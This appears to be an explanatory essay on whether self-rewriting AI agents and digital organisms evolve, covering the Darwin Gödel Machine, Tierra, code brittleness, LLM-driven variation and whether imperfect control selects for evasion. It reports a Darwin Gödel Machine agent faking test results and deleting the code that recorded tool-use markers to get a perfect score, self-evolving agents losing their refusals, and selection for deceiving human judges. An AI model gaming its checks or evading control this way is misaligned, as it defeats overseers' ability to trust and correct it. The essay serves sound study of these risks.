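Over 80 rounds on SWE-bench, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. It reached only 39% when the original agent did all the editing, and 23% when the program kept just the latest working agent instead of an archive. Two of the winning agent's ancestors scored below their own parents, so a breeder who kept only improvements would have discarded them. One run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

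### What did the work?

Judging from their logs, agents that rewrite themselves seem to improve by a process less deliberate than design. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, checked whether a rewrite was especially good at fixing the failure that had prompted it. Of 145 rewrites, 12 fixed that failure, but about 16 would have if the choice of failure had made no difference. A typical rewrite in the main SWE-bench run fixed about seven tasks and broke about six.

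Scores were heritable, though. The slope of children's scores against their parents' was 0.65, so parents who scored ten points above average would have children about 6.5 points above it. Rong He simulated the run with rewrites whose average effect was zero, using the machine's own rules for choosing parents. The best simulated agent typically reached 51%, against 50% in the real run. The simulation shows that selection among hit-or-miss changes is enough to explain the rise. It doesn't prove that the rewrites were aimless, because it used measurements from the same runs, and the proposals were meant to be general rather than to fix one bug.

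That supports Boudry and Friederich's view that who directs the selection matters more than who directs the variation. It also means the machine is more Darwinian than its makers' talk of self-improvement implies. Self-editing did help in another way, since about half the agents' attempts to rewrite themselves produced a working child, compared with a third when the original agent did the editing.

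### Breeder or early ecosystem?

Boudry writes that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the Darwin Gödel Machine as "edging closer" to an ecosystem, because it explores without a fixed destination and improves its own ability to write code. Boudry objects that people chose the coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and that scores on them largely determine which agents reproduce.

For the published experiments, Boudry has the better case. People wrote the tests and the formula for choosing parents, and the agents could not change either. Every agent ran in a sandbox with a time limit. In some rounds the program also gave the agent a goal the designers had written, such as to stop handing in empty answers.

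But selecting for a benchmark score isn't the same as selecting for a trait. The language model sometimes made up results for software tests it had never run. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, explains that the agent later took these invented results as evidence that its code worked. The researchers started a separate run to breed this habit out. They marked each genuine use of a tool and scored agents out of 2, using the markers to detect fakes. One agent reached 1.67 without cheating. Another scored 2 after only two rewrites in its line of descent, by deleting the code that recorded the markers, although the instructions forbade it. The researchers caught this because they had kept a record of every change, whereas selecting on scores alone would have favored the agent that cheated.

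The direction of research gives the other side more support. Zhang and colleagues left the rules for choosing parents outside the agents' reach because evolving them would have taken too much computing, not for safety. Those rules are also code, so an agent bred to edit code could in principle edit them, and Zhang and colleagues call this a promising next step. Related systems, most of them later, have moved part of the way:

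- *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs.
- Two others, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent (which came before the Darwin Gödel Machine), let agents edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports.
- In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a reviewer that gives early feedback evolves alongside the coding agents. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) notes that the full Polyglot test still follows.

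The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) likewise takes a set of benchmarks as an input. Engineers are handing over more of the variation and some of the judging, but in the last two systems an outside benchmark still influences which variants are selected. An ecosystem would begin when outside benchmarks no longer influenced selection.

### What would settle the classification

The Darwin Gödel Machine offers a measurable threshold of the kind that Rana and Singh ask for, because its formula gives every agent an expected number of children. An auditor could compare that number with the actual count of descendants, including any copies outside the archive. If the counts agree, and the population evolves in a different direction when people change the benchmark, people are breeding it. If some lineages keep leaving more descendants than the formula predicts because of something they inherit, they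 are under selection that nobody imposed. Copying that continued after the operators had shut the program down would be conclusive evidence of such selection.

This count would miss the agent that deleted the markers, because the formula would have rewarded it. To catch that, the auditor needs a second test that the agents can't see or alter. If scores rise on the official test but not on the hidden one, the people in charge are breeding for something they didn't want. Such a failure of breeding may be dangerous, but it doesn't yet make the system an ecosystem.

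Open-weight models have no formula to compare with, so the evidence would have to come from the machines they run on. Boudry's description of many breeders fits as long as somebody chose to install every copy. Müller and colleagues would be right about any lineage that appeared on computers whose owners had never installed it, if its altered copies kept spreading in the same way and some spread better than others because of inherited differences. They do not present the self-copying experiments they cite as an example of such a lineage.

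## Whether evolving programs could live outside their virtual machine

To spread across computers whose owners never installed it, a lineage would have to run in code that those computers execute. Ray doubted in the 1990s that such a lineage could evolve, writing in *Living Together* that normal machine languages are "probably too brittle to support digital evolution". If he was right, an escaped program could at most spread like an ordinary worm, without evolving.

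The rarity of working programs in a language doesn't show that a random mutation is likely to break one, because a mutant is a near copy of a working program and not a random program. *Learning and Complexity in Genetic Auto-Adaptive Systems*, an early study that used Tierra, argues that most existing languages are brittle in this way because almost none of their possible programs work. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) generated three billion random sequences in Avida's language and found only 170 that could copy themselves, yet about 97% of those at least doubled their fitness within 1,000 generations. Measuring how brittle a language is therefore requires mutating working programs and counting how many still work.

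### Where the figures come from

*Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) provides the comparison most directly relevant to Ray's conjecture. It reports that several to tens of per cent of mutations leave a working program in languages designed for digital evolution, compared with only fractions of one per cent in x86, the machine code of most desktop computers. It adds that a population ideally needs 10% to 40% of its mutations to be neutral, because harmless changes let a lineage keep varying until a useful change appears.

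The source cited for the x86 figure, *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages* (Ofria, Adami and Collier, 2002), reports results for a version of redcode, not x86. In that language, over 99.7% of the mutations that affected executed code were harmful. Redcode is the language of Core War, a 1984 game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer. Its instructions carry numbers, as real machine code instructions do, and a random change to an instruction or its number seldom leaves a combination that makes sense. But no real processor runs redcode, so the figure is a reasonable guess about x86 and not a measurement of it.

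The hand-written program that Ofria and colleagues used to start their Avida runs was also very fragile, since only 0.5% of its possible single mutations were harmless. (This figure isn't strictly comparable with the redcode percentage, which leaves out mutations in code that never runs.) Yet it evolved much more robust descendants. In redcode, no beneficial mutation occurred in any of 100 runs after the first 70 generations, although every run lasted at least 2,000. So a program that starts with a low share of harmless mutations may still evolve, depending partly on whether mutations in its language can lead to sturdier versions of the same program.

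Ray had tried four instruction sets without learning which features made the difference. Ofria and colleagues compared five, with 100 runs of each. Of the sets that adapted poorly, the one with the clearest explanation lacked the patterns that programs use to find places in their own code. Its programs had to give distances as numbers, could hardly ever change length, and behaved more like redcode. Real machine code also relies heavily on numerical addresses, so it probably has the same handicap.

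### How brittle code slows adaptation

Suppose each copy of a program has one mutation on average, with the number varying at random from copy to copy, and each mutation has a probability *v* of leaving the program working, whatever the other mutations do. About 37% of copies (*e*^(−1)) will then have no mutation at all. The share that works, mutated or not, is *e*^(−(1−*v*)). Subtracting one from the other gives the share of copies that are working mutants:

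*e*^(−(1−*v*)) − *e*^(−1)

If 30% of mutations are viable, then 50% of copies work, made up of 37% that are exact and about 13% that are working mutants. If only 0.3% of mutations are viable, working mutants make up about 0.1% of copies. A population with such brittle code can still persist, because more than a third of its copies work. But nearly all of these are identical to their parents, so selection has almost no variation to act on.

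A higher mutation rate wouldn't help, because it would put mutations in more copies but also break more of them. For code this brittle, one mutation per copy is already the best rate. At five per copy, only about 0.01% of mutants still work.

The brittle population produces about 120 times fewer working mutants, but it could make up the difference by being about 120 times as large. More generations would also help. Iliopoulos and colleagues mention a laboratory population of *E. coli* bacteria that evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations, and they estimate that a computer virus could go through that many within weeks. Brittleness therefore delays an improvement that takes a single mutation but doesn't rule it out.

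Improvements that take several mutations are much harder to reach. If the effects of mutations are independent, 9% of double mutants work in the first language and about 0.0009% in the second, a ratio of 10,000 to one. The example also understates the disadvantage of brittle code because it counts every working mutant as useful raw material, whereas the few harmless redcode mutations were almost all neutral.

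### What happens when people mutate real code

Stephanie Forrest, who had thought Ray's first plan hopeless, later helped produce some of the best evidence against the idea that ordinary code is brittle. She and her colleagues made random edits to 22 programs, including web servers, compression tools and sorting routines (Schulte, Fry et al., 2012, *Software Mutational Robustness*). When they edited the compiled instructions for Intel processors, an average of 39.6% of the altered versions still passed all their tests.

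Weak tests explain part of that figure. An image-handling program whose tests exercised only 15% of its source code scored 90%. But four sorting programs whose tests covered every instruction scored between 21% and 26%. Schulte and colleagues then applied 250 successive edits to one sorting program, keeping only the versions that passed its tests. The later versions tolerated further edits better than the original, so a lineage can drift a long way from its ancestor without breaking.

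These results are about a hundred times higher than the redcode figure, largely because the experiments used different kinds of mutation and different standards of success. Schulte and colleagues only deleted, duplicated or swapped whole instructions, while mutations in redcode could produce any instruction with any number. Schulte and colleagues also accepted any version that gave the right output, however slowly. Ofria and colleagues counted a self-copying program that became slower as a failure, because it would lose to its competitors. Accidental damage to a file is more like the redcode mutations, since it garbles bits regardless of where instructions begin or end. The 39.6% therefore shows that a language's brittleness depends on the kind of change and the standard of success, but not that an escaped program would evolve by accident.

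In July 2026, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues went further in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, using the instruction set of the Z80, a real processor found in many home computers of the 1980s. They began with about 524,000 programs of 32 random bytes each. In each round they joined pairs of programs end to end, ran the result and split it in two again. The system had no command for reproduction, so a program spread only if its own instructions happened to copy it over its partner.

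Self-copying programs appeared consistently. The first type to dominate copied itself two bytes at a time and needed all 32 bytes to do it. Later, a type that used a single Z80 instruction to copy a whole block of memory took over. It needed only a few bytes and survived mutation more often. Lineages then filled the free space with code for calculating polynomials, which Cicala and colleagues rewarded with more frequent pairings. The second type also took over without these rewards, though more slowly.

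If Ray's conjecture is about instruction sets alone, it is therefore wrong for at least one real machine. But the Z80 programs ran in an emulator, under conditions that no desktop computer offers. Each pair of programs ran for up to a fixed number of instructions, and whatever bytes remained went into the next round. An ordinary operating system would terminate many broken programs at their first forbidden operation. How brittle programs are outside a virtual machine thus depends on how the operating system responds to errors as well as on the processor's instruction set.

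There is little evidence from programs running directly on ordinary computers. *Taking the redpill* (Sperl, 2011) reports that, in experiments from 2010 and 2011, x86 code was very brittle and could not evolve directly, but it describes the first runs with a more robust code as very promising. Tierra's early bursts of novelty showed that a promising start is far from lasting adaptation.

### The record of computer viruses

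Computer viruses have been copying themselves on real machines for decades, which makes them the longest test of whether self-copying software evolves in the wild. Over 700,000 new malicious programs appeared in 2007, and as far as Iliopoulos and colleagues knew, people had engineered all of them. Even viruses that rewrote their own code kept the same functions from one generation to the next.

Random corruption has produced some working variants of computer viruses. It altered an inessential part of a virus called CIH, which could still replicate. A bug in Microsoft Word corrupted macro viruses, which are written in the scripting language of Word documents, creating thousands of variants. Some still worked, because the damage often had no effect as long as the one command that copied the virus was intact.

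Such accidents produce heritable variation, and some variants probably spread further than others, so viruses have evolved in that limited sense. But Iliopoulos and colleagues report no series of accidents that built up a new ability step by step, and new abilities are what would make an evolving program hard to predict.

This record only partly supports Ray's conjecture. Virus writers generally want a program that does what they intended, so they have had little reason to make their code evolvable. Decades of viruses that don't evolve are therefore much better evidence about ordinary software that escapes than about software designed to evolve. The record also comes almost entirely from a time when no program could competently rewrite another.

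### Whether language models remove the obstacle

All the brittleness figures are for random changes, but a language model, like a programmer, does not change code at random. If most of the variants it writes work, brittleness no longer matters much.

Core War is a good test because random mutation failed with its language, redcode, in Avida. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and then repeatedly modify fighting programs called warriors. The model knew little redcode, and the warriors it wrote in one attempt beat an average of only 1.7% of 294 warriors written by people. The researchers then ran 1,000 rounds of modification and selection against each human warrior in turn. Together, the resulting specialists beat 89% of the human warriors and beat or tied with 96%.

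But each specialist alone beat or tied with only about 28%. When Kumar and colleagues made each new warrior fight all its predecessors, the warriors became more general, and one of them beat 80% of a larger collection of human-written warriors. Other researchers had evolved warriors by random mutation, but mostly in small versions of the game. The experiment shows that a model can supply useful variation in a brittle language, but it doesn't measure how much the model added, because Kumar and colleagues did not run their system with random mutations for comparison.

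About half of the rewrites by the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents produced a working child, roughly several hundred times the 0.1% in the example of brittle code. Rong He's simulation indicates that selection can build on such a supply of working programs even when the changes are unreliable.

The borrowed modules and inherited lessons that *Evolvable AI* describes would also help. A lineage that borrows a working module can skip the useless intermediate steps that are hard to get through when code is brittle. Steels calls the potential speed of such evolution "deeply alarming" in the statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

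How much faster it would be is partly a mathematical question. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population whose members choose between two actions, only one of which lets them reproduce in any given generation. A lineage grows fastest when the share of its members choosing each action matches how often that action succeeds. If one action succeeds 80% of the time but only half the members choose it, the lineage's long-run growth factor per generation is about 18% below the best possible.

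When the environment changes, the population has to find the new proportion. Natural selection can only spread members that already behave correctly, which can take arbitrarily long if they are rare. Members that learn and pass on what they learned don't depend on the right behaviour already being common. Members that also create several variants of themselves and keep the best adapt faster still, if they learn well enough. More variants always help, but with diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so a hundred variants give only about twice the gain of ten.

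The model also shows how directed variation can go wrong. If the test used to judge variants doesn't match what helps them reproduce, more search brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner. Natural selection can eventually correct the error, but Lo and Zhao warn that this may be slow. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people supplied the test. Programs in the wild would have to estimate what would help them spread, or wait to see which variants survived.

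Language models therefore weaken Ray's argument considerably. Brittle code is still a good reason to think that an ordinary self-copying program won't start evolving through random errors, but it gives little assurance about programs that a language model rewrites. The Core War experiment was safe because redcode runs only in its simulator and the researchers controlled every round, and neither protection depends on the code being brittle.

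### The gap between copying and evolving

Müller and colleagues point out that AI models have already copied themselves in tests, but this shows only that they can replicate. To evolve, the copies would also have to keep finding the resources to run, and vary in ways that their descendants inherit and that affect how many descendants they leave.

Copying doesn't automatically produce heritable variation. Digital files normally copy exactly, so a model that duplicates its weights produces a clone. The clone's descendants inherit what it learns only if that learning is included in the next copy. Some replicators can't vary usefully. About 3% of the self-copying programs that LaBar and colleagues found were "evolutionarily sterile", meaning that they failed to double their fitness in the time allowed. These programs used a language designed for evolution, so the percentage can't be applied to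 AI systems.

A replicator built by skilled designers isn't necessarily a good ancestor either. LaBar and colleagues compared 58 of the randomly generated replicators with one that Avida's designers had written at the same length of 15 instructions. Each of the 58 evolved a new trait in at least one of its ten runs. The designers' program did so in only one of its ten, the poorest result in the group. Similarly, an AI system might copy itself reliably but have little capacity to evolve, and watching it make one copy wouldn't show whether that was the case.

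Computing resources are a larger obstacle for AI than they were for earlier digital organisms. Tierra's ancestor takes up 50 bytes. A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly three billion times as much, and needs expensive processors to run at a useful speed. Large populations and short generations could in principle compensate for brittle code, but they are much harder to achieve at that size. A lineage could stay small by passing on only settings or code, as in Spore.fun and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and using a model that runs elsewhere, but whoever ran the model could then cut off the lineage's access to it.

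The requirement also applies in every generation. Suppose half of a program's altered copies work, and one in ten of those finds a computer on which it can keep running. The program must then make twenty copies in its lifetime to replace itself. If it makes only fifteen, the lineage shrinks by a quarter each generation. A test that provides a prepared machine and ends after the first copy does not measure whether a program can produce enough surviving copies to replace itself.

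Even a growing lineage might not be evolving. An unaltered worm can spread to millions of computers, and so can a varied population whose success depends only on which machines its members happen to reach. To tell whether a lineage was evolving, an investigator would need records of descent and inherited changes over many generations. Tierra could keep these records, but outside a sandbox nobody would have them unless the people responsible for the program had arranged it beforehand.

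## What evolves when nobody sets the goal

If a lineage of programs established itself on other people's computers, its behaviour would depend on which traits got its members copied. Müller and colleagues disagree with their critics, Boudry and Friederich, about how close AI is to that point, but both sides expect selfish traits to evolve when nobody imposes the selection. Tierra is still the most detailed test of that expectation among programs.

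### Tierra's first runs

On the night of 3 January 1990, Ray put the 80-instruction ancestor into an empty soup and watched a bar chart of the population by program size. According to Levy, programs of 79 instructions soon overtook the ancestor, and slightly shorter ones followed. The settings favoured short programs, so this much was predictable. Then a bar appeared for programs of only 45 instructions.

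Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* shows how a single flipped bit can produce a parasite, a program that runs a neighbour's copying routine. The ancestor labels its parts with four-digit patterns, with 1100 marking the start of its copying routine and 1110 marking the end of the program. If a mutation flips the third digit of 1100, the pattern becomes 1110, a false end marker in the middle of the program. The program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45 into its daughter, which lacks the copying routine. When the daughter calls the routine by its pattern, execution passes to the nearest match, which is in a neighbour's code.

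At Ray's usual rates, copying errors alone would produce this exact mutation about once every 4 to 10 million executed instructions, so parasites never took long to appear.

The hosts' first defence exploited the way parasites borrow code. A parasite runs the host's routine on its own simulated processor, whose registers hold the parasite's length and location. The ancestor measures itself once and keeps the figures. Immune hosts don't keep them, according to an account on the website of the arts festival Ars Electronica, so a parasite running their code loses its own figures and can't copy itself again. Immune hosts have to measure themselves before every replication, but Levy reports that the protection more than made up for the extra time.

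Some parasites then also evolved to measure themselves each time, which restored what the host's code had erased. Ray also found a 51-instruction parasite, one step removed from the 45-instruction type, that could live alongside a resistant host. Fourteen other parasites of the same length failed against that host, so length didn't explain its survival.

Later hosts exploited the parasites. One of these "hyper-parasites" differed from the ancestor in 19 of its 80 instructions, and two of the changes mattered most. Its copying routine now jumped into the host's own reproductive loop instead of returning control to the program that had called it. That loop measured the host again each time, overwriting the registers of any processor that passed through with the host's length and location. A parasite's processor that went through the loop therefore copied the host from then on. *Hyper-parasites*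 (Ray, 1996) illustrates how the host could then produce two daughters at once. Parasites died out at around 550 million executed instructions, and Ray told Levy that the defence had seemed "ironclad".

Without parasites, the population became genetically uniform, and programs of 61 instructions took over that could reproduce only in groups. Each program returned to its own beginning by jumping to a pattern at the end of the neighbour just before it in memory, and execution then continued into its own first instruction. This worked only if the neighbour had a similar genome. It let programs shorten their patterns from four digits to three, which helped make them 24% shorter than the ancestor, so they took less computation to copy.

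But each jump now passed through another program's territory. A 27-instruction "cheater" evolved. It sat between two cooperators and captured the processor as it passed from one to the other. The whole sequence took about a billion instructions, or three and a half days at the speed of Ray's laptop.

### What happened in run after run

Parasites were the most dependable result. Levy reports that they appeared within a few million instructions in run after run, and that an arms race followed. Immune hosts evolved in only some runs, and hosts only sometimes went on to become hyper-parasites. Ray adds, on his page about *immunity*, that parasites generally returned after a time, so the advantage alternated between hosts and parasites.

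Parasites also appear in systems that Ray didn't design. In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (2021), Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg started with a hand-made program that copied other programs with occasional errors. Short parasites arose almost immediately, because they took less time to copy. The copiers also became shorter and evolved a way to slow replication, which reduced the parasites' advantage.

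*Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* goes further and argues that any parasite-free state is unstable, even one that good defences have produced. This may be because maintaining a defence takes resources but brings no benefit once the parasites have gone, so selection favours individuals that drop it.

The resemblance to natural ecology is less impressive than it looks. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* takes it as a sign that life has only a limited set of possible interactions, in computers as in nature. But Ray, a tropical ecologist, designed Tierra, borrowed parts of its language from molecular biology and then interpreted the results. He conceded that prior knowledge shapes interpretation, writing that "what we see is what we know". The mechanisms don't depend on interpretation, since anyone can read the code, but an ecologist might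 well overlook a kind of interaction that has no counterpart in a forest.

### What "selfish" means for a program

In the broadest sense, a trait is selfish if it spreads copies of itself, with or without any intention. Ray wrote in 1995 that evolution "never escapes from its ultimate imperative: self-replication". By that standard, natural selection always produces selfishness, but this is nearly true by definition. Even the cooperators count as selfish, since they spread because cooperating reduced the resources needed to copy them.

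The claim becomes informative if "selfish" means spreading *at the expense of others*. Tierra supports this too, though surprisingly the programs that took processor time from others were the hyper-parasites, which began as defenders. The parasites used their own processor time and left the host's code intact. Ray says they did hosts "no direct harm, except as competitors" for space.

Parasites harmed the hosts they exploited but could also keep the community more diverse. Ray started a soup with twenty sizes of host and turned mutation off, and after 30 million instructions only eight sizes remained. When he repeated the experiment with a parasite added, sixteen sizes remained, counting the parasite. Levy explains that the parasites held back the dominant hosts, which left room for weaker ones.

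Boudry and Friederich write that cooperation evolves only under specific conditions, as it did in Tierra. The cooperators appeared after hyper-parasites had filled the soup with close relatives, a situation in which biologists also expect animals to cooperate. Ray made another kind of partnership by hand, cutting the ancestor into two overlapping programs that could reproduce only together, and the pair persisted. He did not know whether such a partnership had ever evolved by itself. Cooperation can therefore be stable once it exists, but parasitism evolved much more easily from the ancestor because it required only one changed bit.

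### How far the rules decide the outcome

Parasites could evolve in Tierra only because Ray let programs execute one another's code, which Avida forbids by default. Ray's detailed studies of Tierra's ecology also used only settings that favoured small programs, and therefore parasites.

Nobody had set a goal for the programs in Tierra, but Ray's rule for allotting processor time gave selection something to exploit. At the end of a run of fifteen billion instructions, he found a program that had doubled its share of processor time. Its genome was 36 instructions long, but its name in Ray's collection, 72etq, records a size of 72. A program's official size is the amount of memory it has claimed, and Tierra can allot time in proportion to size, so the program had apparently doubled its time by claiming twice the memory it needed.

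People can also use the rules to reward useful programs, as Cicala and colleagues did when they rewarded their Z80 programs for calculating polynomials. A program that couldn't copy itself was soon overwritten, however good its answers were, so the lineages that came to dominate usually could both copy themselves and calculate polynomials. This falls between imposed and unimposed selection, because people chose the reward but left copying to the programs.

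With language models, it is harder to tell what selection has contributed. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) put language-model agents in a simulated world. When agents had to compete to survive, attacks made up 9% to 14% of their actions even at moderate pressure. When all of them survived but had to compete for mates, attacks disappeared. The difference shows how much the designer's rules matter, but the aggression hadn't evolved in the simulation. The paper attributes all the behaviour to the model's earlier training.

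### When people set the goal and miss

Imposed selection typically fails in a different way, because a population can do very well on the test without serving the test's purpose. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from researchers.

In one experiment, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could move across the ground, so he scored them on their average speed over a short trial. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, which gave them a high speed for the length of the trial without legs.

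In another case, a system that repairs software by evolution had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The evolved program always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains no numbers out of order.

People copied the tower and the sorting program because these had scored well, whereas a Tierran parasite spread at a rival's expense. The scoring was flawed, and it could be fixed. Sims could let the creatures settle before scoring started, and a programmer can add a test that counts the numbers in the list. When people don't impose selection, there is no score to correct, so they can only change the conditions under which the programs compete.

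*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* uses a model to show that imposed selection can also produce deception. If a system's reproductive success is the sum of its real usefulness and whatever it gains by misleading its human judges, selection increases both. Suppose an honest design scores 10 for usefulness, while a rival scores only 9 but gains 3 by misleading the judges. With a total of 12, the rival reproduces 1.2 times as fast, and if it starts as 1% of the population, it passes half after 26 generations.

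The paper tentatively recommends basing reproduction on objective criteria instead of human judgement. This removes the human judge, who can be flattered, but the criteria can still be wrong, as they were when the empty list passed the objective sorting tests.

### A simulated market of language models

Until recently, there were few experiments on selection among AI agents. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of twenty agents, all using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, with two multiplications of five-digit numbers and a subtraction.

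An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, each wrong answer cost it 500. In the other, mistakes carried no fine, but each token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote cost one unit. When an agent's balance went negative, it went bankrupt and the experimenters' program replaced it. The program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the language model write a variation of that survivor's prompt. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and weren't told the payment rules, so they couldn't plan around the rules.

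A third population had no payments at all. The program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen survivors. This control shows what the rewriting does without selection. The averages over ten runs were:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
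| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No payments | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

An agent that wrote 309 tokens in the second market lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Agents with terse prompts lasted longer and left more descendants, and by the end the prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". Models do long arithmetic better when they write out the steps, so selection against longer outputs also removed most of the correct answers. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

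In the control, accuracy seemed to drift upward without any selection, although the rise wasn't statistically significant, so some of the improvement in the first market may have come from the rewriting. The rewriting can't explain the collapse in the second market, because that went against the drift.

By the definitions used for Tierra, the selection in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment was imposed, because they set the prices, decided which agents could be parents and had a program do the copying. They describe the selection as emerging from the market and not from a specified fitness function, but they also call their design "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function", which is the better description. The agents never traded or communicated, and no parasite could have evolved, because an agent had no access to another's prompt or balance.

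They compare the result to the selfish behaviour Hendrycks predicts, since the surviving agents collected their pay and gave almost nothing useful in return. The result is closer to the empty list, because wrong answers brought an agent no advantage and accuracy fell only because it was tied to something that cost money. A real customer who checked the answers would stop paying for them. The danger is greater in markets where customers can't or don't check, and there the experiment gives a good reason to worry about cheap agents even if none of them copies itself.

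### Agents that rewrite themselves

Researchers also call a single agent "self-evolving" if it edits its own notes, tools or instructions as it works. Like the agent in Continual Harness, it is usually learning rather than evolving. Its changes are still relevant because feedback determines which of them last, and they can have effects that nobody was checking for.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent before and after three rounds of fixing ordinary software bugs. During those rounds, the agent wrote down strategies that had worked, but its underlying model did not change. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised that share to 66.9%.

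The decline could also be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

In another of their experiments, variants did undergo selection. A program searched for the arrangement of steps that scored best on coding problems, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning arrangement looked harmless because it only generated three answers and combined them. But it tended to favor the most detailed answer, and more detailed answers to harmful requests are usually more harmful. People had chosen the coding score, so this selection was imposed.

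*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) gave each self-modifying personal assistant an unmodified twin and set both the same tasks, because a before-and-after comparison can't easily show whether a particular failure came from the agent's changes or from chance. The modified assistants completed 47.2% of the test tasks, against 35.7% for the twins. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the twins failed none. One modified assistant, for example, had built a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, instead of by default.

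The zero is misleading because the researchers had searched for tests that the twin would pass and the modified assistant would fail. Across every version of the tests they tried, the modified assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the twins failed 833 (24%). Even this gap probably overstates the typical difference, since the researchers were looking for such a gap from the start. A rise of about a third is still serious, and neither the users nor the researchers had instructed the assistants to become less safe.

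These agents were rewarded for finishing tasks and pleasing users, and none of them gained extra copies of itself by becoming less safe. Caution declined because the feedback didn't select for it, much as accuracy declined when only token use was penalized. These studies fit Boudry's view of AI as something people breed, and they also show that breeders can unintentionally lose a trait they value if they select for something else and don't keep checking for it.

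We would need different evidence to predict what a population would do outside a sandbox. The market's agents could earn money only by answering, and the assistants in SEABench worked on the files of a fictional user. Tierra gave programs regular turns on the processor whatever they did. Programs in the wild would have to get processor time from people, who can pay for a service, ignore a small theft or shut a machine down. Parasitism is an obvious possibility because it evolves so readily, but a lineage that did useful work for the owners of its computers might spread further than one that stole from them. None of these experiments made useful lineages compete with parasitic ones.

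## Whether imperfect confinement selects for evasion

Deleting a program's copies or shutting down the machines it runs on affects which copies are left to reproduce. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this makes evolving AI especially hard to control. In a passage Boudry quotes, they write that any control will select for the ability to get around it "unless 100% efficient". The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research goes further, saying that imperfect control over reproduction selects for escape more strongly than for anything else. Boudry accepts this part of their argument.

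### How a partial control can defeat itself

Antibiotic resistance is the model for the argument. An antibiotic kills most of the bacteria it reaches, but a few may have a mutation that keeps the drug out or changes the part of the cell it attacks, as *Optimal Multi-Drug Therapies for Antimicrobial Resistance with Horizontal Transfer* explains. Those few survive, multiply in the space the others left and pass on the mutation, so the population is more resistant to the next dose.

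The same thing happens to programs if some survive a control partly because of something they inherited, and reproduce before people apply the control again. Suppose 100 of a million copies of a program have an inherited trait that lets them evade the control half the time, and the control removes 99% of the other copies. After each round, the survivors multiply until there are a million copies again.

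| Round | Evaders' share before the control | Share of all copies the control removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 99% |
| 3 | 20% | 89% |
| 4 | 93% | 54% |

An evader has a 50% chance of surviving each round and any other copy has a 1% chance, so the ratio of evaders to others grows 50-fold per round. The people running the control would notice almost nothing during the first two rounds. By the fourth, the unchanged control removes only about half the population.

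Evasion can spread even if it greatly reduces reproduction. If evaders leave only half as many copies as the others each time the population regrows, the ratio of evaders to others still grows 25-fold per round, and evaders make up 61% of the population after three rounds.

Making the control stricter can speed this up. If it removes 99.99% of ordinary copies but still only half of the evaders, about 150 copies survive the first round, and a third of them are evaders. After the second round, nearly all the survivors are evaders. A control this strict comes close to wiping out the population, but it also makes an evader 5,000 times as likely to survive each round as an ordinary copy.

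A weak control selects only weakly for evasion. If a control removes 5% of copies, even a perfect evader gains only about a 5% advantage, less than it would gain by copying 10% faster. Evasion is therefore the most strongly selected trait only when the control is a main cause of death.

Selection can also produce resistance to a control that nobody has applied yet. In *Nonantibiotic-driven evolution reveals rare but predictable routes to broad antibiotic resistance*, researchers grew *E. coli* for 23 days with each of 40 drugs, starting at doses too low to stop its growth. Of these drugs, 21 were not antibiotics, but in rare cases they also led to resistance against many antibiotics. A program might likewise evolve a way around a control as a side effect of adapting to something else.

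### When a partial control still works

The three authors allow one exception, a control that leaves no survivors. Boudry notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated, so this is hard to achieve. But a control doesn't have to be "100% efficient" to achieve it. Smallpox vaccination never protected everybody, but it protected enough people that each case led to fewer than one new case on average, and the chains of infection died out.

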